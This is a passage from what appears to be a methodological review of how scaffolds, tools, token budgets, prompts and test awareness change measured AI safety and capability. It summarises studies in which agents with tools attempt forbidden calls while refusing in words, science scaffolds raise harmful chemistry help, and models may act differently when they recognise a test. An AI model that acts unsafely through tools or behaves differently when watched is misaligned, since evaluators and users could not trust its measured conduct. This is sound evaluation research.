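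A different map-reduce program may not lose the options at all. In a small comparison on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points. A map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a common toolkit for agents, lowered it by 4, and its workers do see the original question. Map-reduce is therefore a treatment with several versions, and the 7.3-point loss applies to one of them.

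The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts also affects measured safety. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only what the prompts asked the model to check. Chains with minimal instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. Chains that strongly urged the model to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, largely because models answered "cannot tell" when the passage contained the answer. Urging the models to look for misconceptions raised their TruthfulQA scores by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Each scaffold in the main study had its own internal prompts, so its estimated effect combines the effects of the architecture and the prompts. A developer who copied the architecture but rewrote the prompts could get a different result.

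### Multiple choice and open answers

If hiding the options from workers changes the score, removing them from the question might too. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The set included safety questions and some from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Questions | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
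| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Open answers raised the scores on all three safety tests and lowered the score on the knowledge test. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a list of options helps a model recognise a fact it could not have recalled, whereas on a sycophancy question the list includes the answer that would please the user.

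The format also changed which model came first. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 per cent and Opus 42.1. On the open versions, Opus scored 75.0 and GPT-5.2 60.0.

These gaps reflect changes in both the question and the scoring. A program reads the letter in a multiple-choice answer, while another model judges an open answer. The judge's configuration can greatly affect the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge model rated between 13.3 and 37.5 per cent of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on which of twelve versions of its instructions it received. That range was the most extreme case, but it exceeds even the sycophancy gap in Gringras's data. Gringras also compared his judge with a simple program that looks for refusal keywords, and found that the program would have created, reversed or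 exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

A model also did most of the checking of his open-answer scores. It found no lenient grading in 30 BBQ answers, but human graders who didn't know which format or model produced each answer would provide stronger evidence. Until such grading is done, the differences of roughly 5 to 20 points are best read as differences between two complete ways of testing rather than in how the models behave.

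Other limits affect the whole study. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model for building the testing software, so its prompts and scoring rules may suit Opus better than the other models. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points, down from 7.3. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. All four benchmarks are proxies, and none measures deception or the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

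The most important limit on applying this result to agents is that the ReAct scaffold gave models almost nothing to act on. Its tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search function over the prompt text, and models called a tool in only about a quarter of runs. The 0.8-point effect is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can send money or open medical records.

### The same requests in chat and with tools

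Early tests of agents with real tools gave alarming results, several of which Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) summarise in *Mind the GAP*. Leading models were "surprisingly compliant" on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. In another study, a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that five models refused less often on all four of its benchmarks once they could look up outside information. Instructions to be safe reversed only part of this drop. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so it is unclear how far the results still hold.

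Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, ran AgentHarm's requests on eight open-weight models, moving from chat to tool use in steps to see where refusals disappear. A system prompt that encouraged the model to act as an agent, without giving it any tools, changed refusal rates by −2.4 to +8.2 points. Showing the model the tools but asking it to reply in conversation lowered refusals by 8.5 to 54.5 points compared with chat. Telling it to carry out the request lowered them by 15.5 to 84.4 points.

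Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 27.3 percentage points in the newer models (the two Gemma 4 models, Ministral 3 and gpt-oss-20b) and by 28.4 to 84.4 points in the older ones (Llama 3.1 and Qwen3). The largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 94.1 per cent of the harmful requests in chat and 9.6 per cent when told to use the tools.

Part of these differences may come from measurement. Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to recognise refusals in the two conditions without tools, and a program that looks for harmful tool calls in the others, so the scoring method changed at the same step where most of the drop begins. The problem is more severe in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), which gave two older open models a rule against transfers of more than $1,000 and asked them to make payments. With a payment tool,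 Llama 3.1 70B attempted forbidden transfers in 12 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on how the request was framed. Without the tool it never gave advice that broke the rule, but it also had no means of making a forbidden transfer. The comparison shows that a model whose advice follows a rule may still break it when acting, but not how much the tool changed the model's tendency to break the rule.

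Matching the requests one by one helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools, and gave them to five open models. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 per cent (Command R 7B) and 52 per cent (Qwen3 14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools. This measure excludes requests that the model granted in chat, so it doesn't count cases where the model behaved more safely with tools.

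Overall, Command R failed to refuse 33 per cent of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 11 per cent with tools. The rate was lower with tools because the model called one on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A product that pushed the model to use tools more often could therefore have a higher rate of unsafe calls.

A model can refuse in its final message and still attempt a forbidden tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on requests for protected data, most of which tried to get round the model's safety training. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79 per cent) it had also attempted a forbidden tool call. An evaluator who read only the final messages would have counted all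 266 runs as safe. For Claude, the share was 7.2 per cent. In some runs the model may have called the tool first and refused afterwards, but by then it would already have had the data.

Two studies avoid much of this difficulty by judging the same kind of output with and without tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept images and text. Each harmful request came with a picture, and in one condition the model could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code before answering. A single judge model decided whether each final answer was a refusal.

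Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools on all three benchmarks. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the studies that count harmful actions. The rate rose from 14.6 to 16.8 per cent for GPT-5.4, from 20.8 to 25.5 for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7 to 51.3 for GLM-5V-Turbo, which had the largest increase. Newer versions were not consistently less affected by tools. The increase was 2.7 points for Kimi K2.5 and 10.4 for Kimi K2.6.

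Takehi and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of tools from that of the longer instructions that come with them by running five commercial models with and without tools, under short and structured prompts. Tools added 3.8 percentage points to the failure rate with short prompts and 4.2 with structured ones, while prompt structure added at most 0.5. What the tools returned seemed to matter little, since a fake zoom that returned the original picture gave nearly the same failure rate as a real one (34.2 against 34.0 per cent). Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures, which suggests that the request loses influence as tool results accumulate. If so, the size of the effect would depend on how long a deployed agent works before it answers, and a short test would underestimate it.

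A complete agent can have a far larger effect. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four GPT models 50 harmful chemistry requests, on their own and then inside five published scaffolds for scientific work. They counted a request as a failure if any of three attempts gave harmful help. GPT-5.2 failed on 2 per cent of the requests by itself, 20 per cent inside ChemToolAgent, 24 per cent inside Biomni and 72 per cent inside DrugAgent. Its failure rate didn't change inside a fourth scaffold, STELLA.

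DrugAgent raised the failure rate by 70 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and none for GPT-6-Luna. No scaffold raised the failure rate of GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the study, when Lee and colleagues sent the requests as written. That is encouraging, but the result covers only one developer's models and 50 requests in one field, with no attempt to disguise their harmful purpose.

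These failure rates depend on both willingness and ability, because an answer counts as a failure only if it gives real help. A scaffold that makes a model better at chemistry could raise the rate without making the model more willing to assist. Someone worried about misuse would still want to know the combined rate, but a developer trying to fix the problem would need to separate the two. The developer would also need to know which part of the scaffold was responsible, and Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

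### What system prompts change

The system prompt is the easiest part of the configuration for a deployer to change, and changing it can have as large an effect as a scaffold. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every request under a neutral system prompt, one that added a reminder to check whether each action was authorised, and one that added encouragement to call tools. GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden call in 31 per cent of runs under the neutral prompt, 73 per cent with the reminder and 16 per cent with the encouragement, a range of 57 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least of the six models, at 80, 95 and 74 per cent.

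Claude's safety rate was steady in large part because it often called no tools, as in 74 per cent of its runs under the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V3.2's safety rate rose from 21 to 50 per cent when the prompt encouraged tool use, because the model then used tools less, for unknown reasons. A firm whose software requires a tool call on every job could not rely on either model's overall figure.

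When Gupta and colleagues tested five models on matched requests, safety instructions reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls in every model. The share fell from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen3 14B. A deployer who adds the same safety instructions to two products built on different models may therefore solve most of the problem in one and much less of it in the other.

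The system prompt can also matter more than the wording of the request. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a security experiment that measured recall, the share of real threats that the model caught. With a neutral request, a security-minded system prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 52.8 to 98.5 per cent. On average across the conditions, the system prompt added 32 percentage points, while security-minded wording in the request added 0.9. Using both gave 85.7 per cent, less than the system prompt alone, so adding the separate effects would not have predicted the combined result.

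Higher recall alone doesn't show that a model has become better at spotting threats, because it may simply be flagging more of everything. The same doubt applies to refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, address it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

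*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) ≈ 1. A higher *d*′ means that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

They gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. Average *d*′ varied little between the kinds, from 2.25 to 2.46, while *c* ranged from 0.302 for prompts that stressed refusing to 0.553 for prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. More detailed prompts also lowered *c* but did not reliably change *d*′.

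For a model with a *d*′ of 2.37, about the average, moving from the answering prompt to the refusing one would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74 to 81 per cent and refusals of harmless requests from about 4 to 7 per cent. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests would show only the first increase. If a deployer's users seldom ask for anything harmful, the extra refusals of harmless requests could easily outnumber the extra refusals of harmful ones.

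The evidence is weaker for the newest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models. Their automatic labels matched a human rater's on only 69 per cent of a sample of the three models' answers, and most disagreements were about whether an answer offered safe help. The models had no tools, so it isn't clear whether prompts shift an agent's actions in the same way.

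Some changes of system prompt make little difference. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for the misuse of long-term memories, compared prompts modelled on those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 50 samples and found no systematic effect on failures. All three prompts were for general-purpose assistants, so they probably differed much less than a prompt that reminds the model to check authorisation differs from one that encourages it to use every tool.

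## How much do scaffolds, tools, budgets and prompts change measured capability?

Safety evaluators usually want to know how often a model behaves badly, which is an average. Evaluators who test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, want to know the best result anyone could get. If a model succeeds in only one configuration out of a hundred, a criminal needs only that one. The estimand is therefore a maximum:

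best(*m*) = max over *v* in *V* of E[*Y*(*m*, *v*)]

*V* is the set of all configurations that people could build around model *m*. An evaluator can try only some of them, so her best result is a lower bound on best(*m*), apart from sampling error. One success proves that the model can do the task, but if every attempt fails, an untried configuration might still succeed.

Repeating a test in the same configuration does little to reduce uncertainty about other configurations. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a hacking task in one scaffold, its success rate in that scaffold is probably below 6 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Another 450 failures would lower that limit to about 0.6 per cent, but the success rate in a different scaffold would be as uncertain as before.

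*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an early example of such under-elicitation. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold built by researchers on Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent in one attempt and 100 per cent in several, so the first score was not the limit of its ability.

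### When a bound carries over to deployment

A success carries over when people outside the test can build the same configuration and face similar tasks. If a model writes a working attack after evaluators remove its safeguards, someone who stole a copy of the model could get the same help, but an ordinary customer might get much less.

A failure carries over only under the stricter condition that the evaluator tried a configuration that works at least as well as any that users or attackers could build. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle for misuse, because evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a copy without safety training. Evaluators lose these advantages if the developer publishes the network or someone steals it, and they may never match the resources of a hostile state. The argument also doesn't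 cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator brought out.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that evaluators put about as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would. It acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved further, so evaluators have no clear point at which to stop. If someone finds a better elicitation technique after release, the developer may learn that it released the model without sufficient safeguards.

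A developer who wants to claim that a model cannot do something therefore has to show how hard evaluators tried to elicit it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out such an argument for cyberattacks, recommends documenting the elicitation and having independent reviewers read the transcripts. It also treats fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task as evidence that the effort was adequate. A cautious threshold can leave a margin for error, but the developer needs to know how much a new scaffold or a larger budget could add to measured capability to choose that margin.

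### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measured the effect of scaffolds on two models in February 2026. It summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, where length is how long a human expert takes. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, the simple ReAct loop and Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one model call suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The software then carries out the highest-rated action.

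METR found no statistically significant difference in either model's time horizon when it replaced its own scaffolds with developers' coding products. It ran the test because sceptics suspected that its scaffolds understated what models could do, since developers had put far more work into products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier measurements of Opus in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier measurements of GPT-5 in Triframe. Opus had the longer time horizon in Claude Code in 50.7 per cent of bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data with replacement). GPT-5 had the longer one in Codex in only 14.5 per cent, so that result leaned towards METR's own scaffold.

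Opus's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at its budget of 8 million tokens, so the budget might have limited the commercial scaffolds' performance. When METR raised it to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest one reason why the commercial scaffolds did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by addressing a user who wasn't there, for instance by offering to save its changes. Opus in Claude Code once noticed only at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and can correct such mistakes as they happen. METR's result applies to agents working alone, so it is weak evidence about how much Claude Code helps a programmer who checks in every few minutes.

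Preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR now uses a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold for each model before running the main test. This is sensible for estimating a model's maximum performance, but each scaffold is a different version of the treatment, so METR's published figures compare pairs of model and scaffold.

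Some critics accused METR of ignoring Claude Code and Codex. They withdrew the criticism when they learned of these tests, though one still found the result surprising. They also objected that METR has too few long tasks, which makes its confidence intervals very wide. A METR researcher replied that much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for all models, so comparisons between models are more precise than the intervals suggest.

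The critics' point about precision still matters for scaffolds. A figure of 50.7 per cent is consistent with two equally good scaffolds, but also with two that differ when the data are too noisy to show which is better. METR acknowledges that its versions of the two products were "rough around the edges" and that a variant called GPT-5-Codex might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does. It doubts the variant would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller improvement could still be substantial.

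### Coding tasks in several scaffolds

Researchers can't tell a scaffold's effect from noise unless they know how much scores vary between runs with the same setup. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with long system prompts and special tools for files. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems scored automatically by running tests.

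Four models attempted the larger of two task sets, with these success rates in their first runs:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7% | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. In a separate set of the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

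The exceptions depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode does not continue a response that has hit the output limit. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could have concluded that OpenCode was the worst scaffold or the best, depending on the model.

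A single tool, web access, had a larger effect. In early runs with it, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. With web access, the test would have partly measured how well an agent finds an existing answer. That skill is useful in some real jobs, but it doesn't help when nobody has solved the problem yet.

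Two other recent studies found similar results for strong models on coding tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests on the same code, starting afresh each time from the code they had left. No scaffold completed more of these series than mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent results in every scaffold but one. GLM-5.3-Flash lost up to 29 points, and it more often broke code that had worked when it had the richer sets of tools.

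In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points for each of two models. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed between scaffolds by a factor of up to about 40. Two scaffolds that score the same with a large token budget could therefore score very differently with a small one.

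In some coding studies the best scaffold depends on the model, but in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) a scaffold called Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three models tested. The study compared seven scaffolds on 350 tasks, with three runs of each combination, and found substantial differences among them. The repeated runs make it unlikely that Hermes Agent's lead was luck, so a good scaffold can sometimes keep its advantage across models.

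### Differences of 20 points and more

Scaffolds had larger effects in a test of general assistants. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The three scaffolds were ReAct, one that used separate calls to plan, act and review the work, and one in which the model wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in the scaffold with a review step (84 per cent) than in ReAct (56 per cent). GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points.

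The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software error on the provider's side. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. For Opus, Starace's statistical model estimates almost the same advantage over ReAct for both of the other scaffolds. Most of the gap is therefore between scaffolds that differ in both tools and structure, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

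Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. That held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so they didn't shrink steadily with capability. Developers therefore can't assume that under-elicitation will disappear as models improve.

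A strong model can also do badly in a scaffold that suits another model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve rerunning the code behind a scientific paper and reporting its results.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 94.9% | not tested |
| Claude Code | not tested | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
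| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |

Opus scores almost twice as high as GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for this kind of task, but the two score about the same in OpenCode. GPT-5.4's scores in Codex and CORE-Agent differ by 44 points, although its reasoning setting was the same in both. Reasoning settings were not the same in every cell, and each task is worth 2.6 points, but neither seems likely to explain a difference that large. Hardy and colleagues found their closest agreement between scaffolds on an earlier version of this benchmark, so scaffolds can give similar results for most models and very different results for one.

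For web agents too, the better scaffold depends on the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. They also found that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on the reproduction tasks and 11 of 12 on a set of coding tasks. An evaluator who runs every model in one general scaffold for fairness may therefore understate what most of them can do.

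Public leaderboard scores for the same model also vary widely between scaffolds. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined submissions to SWE-bench, most of them from teams using their own scaffolds. Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a gap of 29.8 points. These data are observational, so a good score may reflect a more skilled team or more effort on tuning. Only 61 of the 134 entries on the main list named a single identifiable model.

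### Token budgets

An attacker can raise a token budget just by spending more money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. AISI saw no plateau in performance, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

Small token budgets mostly cut off long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon on narrow hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. This horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so it isn't directly comparable with METR's.

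The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI still uses the lower cap for some estimates because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A capped score can be useful for comparing models under equal conditions, as long as it isn't treated as the maximum a model can achieve.

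More tokens don't help on every task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind much of AISI's work on budgets, gave six models far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. The table gives the average gain over the largest budget in common use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
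| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two coding benchmarks show small gains partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25 per cent. METR's Opus test started at 8 million tokens, so its result is consistent with AISI's if most of METR's tasks need fewer than that. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running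 code.

These figures describe the best answer a model gave. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each task and gave credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 points when it was told after each attempt whether it was right. Crediting any correct answer suits an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked. But a patient asking for medical advice can't tell which of several answers is correct, and on HealthBench the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

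Gains from larger budgets may also run out. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports diminishing returns and an eventual plateau in every period of model releases it examined. It estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 25 times as much compute when the model is used. MIRI and AISI looked at different data, so both may be right. Evaluators can check whether a particular model's score on a task is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, the score is only a lower bound.

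### The wording of the prompt

Early studies found that models could be sensitive to the phrasing of a question. One of these, described in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), tested five models on 120 tasks with 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example, and found that certain kinds of rewording significantly improved many models' results. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) cites 2024 work by Mizrahi and colleagues, who got more stable scores by averaging over several phrasings of an instruction than by choosing one.

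*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that models were less accurate on reworded benchmark questions, which could mean that they had relied on familiar wording. But another model had written the reworded questions, and a manual check found that some added or left out information. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from faulty questions.

The more recent *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a model to reword 285 questions about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and kept the 262 rewrites that passed checks for equivalent meaning. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices. These questions concern a propensity, though, and a model's choices could stay steady while its success on hard problems still varied with the wording.

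Small models remain more sensitive to prompt wording. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested whether they were reliable enough for routine steps inside an agent, using 28 combinations of task and model with four equivalent prompts each. None met the required standard under any wording, so the conclusion didn't depend on the prompt. But individual scores varied enough between prompts that the paper warns against relying on a single one.

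Wording still affects larger models' scores on some multiple-choice tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters by the probability they assigned to each answer option. Scoring each option by its highest-scoring paraphrase narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, so part of the apparent difference in knowledge came from how familiar the wording was. The method doesn't apply directly to an agent that writes and tests code, and changing the answer format can have a separate effect, as it did for safety scores.

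The available evidence suggests that harmless rewording affects current large models less than it affected early ones, but none of it tests the strongest models on long agent tasks. Liu and Han cite a study by Mahmud and colleagues in which the model least affected by rewording under mini-SWE-agent was not the least affected under OpenCode. If that finding is right, robustness to wording depends partly on the scaffold.

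Changing what a prompt asks for can change measured accuracy. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, because they withheld correct answers when they weren't sure they had enough information. An evaluator might mistake this effect of the instruction for a lack of research skill.

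### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies summarise their results. The gap between the best and worst scaffold grows with the number of scaffolds, even if all of them are equally good. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two identical scaffolds will differ by about 1.7 points on average, and the best and worst of nine by about 4.5. This can explain many of the small published differences, but not the 29.8-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

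How well the scaffold fits the model and the test seems to matter more. Liu and Han describe a case in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. A comparison of that scaffold with another could show a gap of 50 points or none, depending on whether someone had done a few days of engineering. Training has a similar effect, since the fine-tuned models in *DCAS* did worse in scaffolds they had not been trained in. METR compared its own established scaffolds with polished commercial products and checked failed runs for technical faults, which may partly explain why it found so little difference.

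Older models may also have needed more help. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot. In Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 scored between 93 and 95 per cent on the larger task set in all three scaffolds. A score that high leaves little room for a scaffold to help, but Opus 5.5's results also varied little on the 45 hardest tasks, of which it solved 36 to 38. This is probably because newer models already plan, check their work and recover from errors without a scaffold that makes them do so. Opus 4.7's results on GAIA show that this doesn't hold everywhere.

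The small effects come mostly from coding tasks, where every serious scaffold gives the model a command line and the model can test its own work. On other tasks, the scaffold may determine what information the model gets or how it has to act. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing one scaffold setting cut GPT-4o's successes on customer-service tasks from 10 out of 15 to 6. *DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning about legal rules, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60 per cent on one set of numerical questions in the Terminus-KIRA scaffold, well above its score in Codex. An evaluator who finds that scaffolds hardly affect a model's programming therefore has little reason to assume the same for research, clerical work or customer service.

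## What if being tested itself changes the behaviour?

Even if an evaluator exactly copies a firm's scaffold, tools, token budget, prompts and mix of tasks, the measured rate may not hold in deployment if the model detects signs of a test and behaves differently. The same problem occurs in clinical trials, where taking part can affect patients whichever treatment they get.

### Extra care and being watched

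A trial engagement effect is any effect of taking part in a study other than through the treatment given. In *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) describe how such effects could arise in a trial of two operations for obesity. The invitation alone may make people more aware of the risks of obesity, so some may start exercising even if they decline to join. Those who join attend regular clinic visits, where staff may suggest changes to their diet. Participants may also report a better quality of life just because they are getting more attention. Hawthorne effects are the effects of knowing that one is being observed.

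These effects are hard to measure because researchers can seldom randomly assign people to take part in a trial or stay out of it. Dahabreh and colleagues cite a partial exception, in which researchers randomly chose whether to ask people for informed consent and then gave everyone a placebo. The people who had not given consent reported better sleep. Since nobody got an active drug, the difference must have come from the consent procedure or from chance.

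In AI evaluation, extra care corresponds to conditions that exist only in the test, such as disabled safeguards. These are part of the configuration, so an evaluator can remove them by matching the deployed system more closely. Behaving differently when watched corresponds to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. Doctors tell patients that they are in a trial, but a model usually has to infer that it is being tested from the text it receives, which may still contain clues even when the evaluator copies the deployed configuration more faithfully.

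### The difference carries over, but the level does not

Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, treat taking part as a second intervention alongside the treatment. Let *Y*(*s*, *a*) be the outcome a person would have under treatment *a*, where *s* = 1 means trial conditions and *s* = 0 means usual care. The comparison between treatments *a* and *a*′ then has two versions:

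Under trial conditions: E\*[*Y*(1, *a*) − *Y*(1, *a*′)]

Under usual care: E\*[*Y*(0, *a*) − *Y*(0, *a*′)]

One effect is what we would see if everyone in the target population got the trial's extra visits and attention along with the treatment. Doctors usually want to know the treatment's effect under usual care, but the trial has no data on anyone under usual care. We can't estimate that effect from patients outside the trial if unmeasured factors influence both which treatment they get and how they fare.

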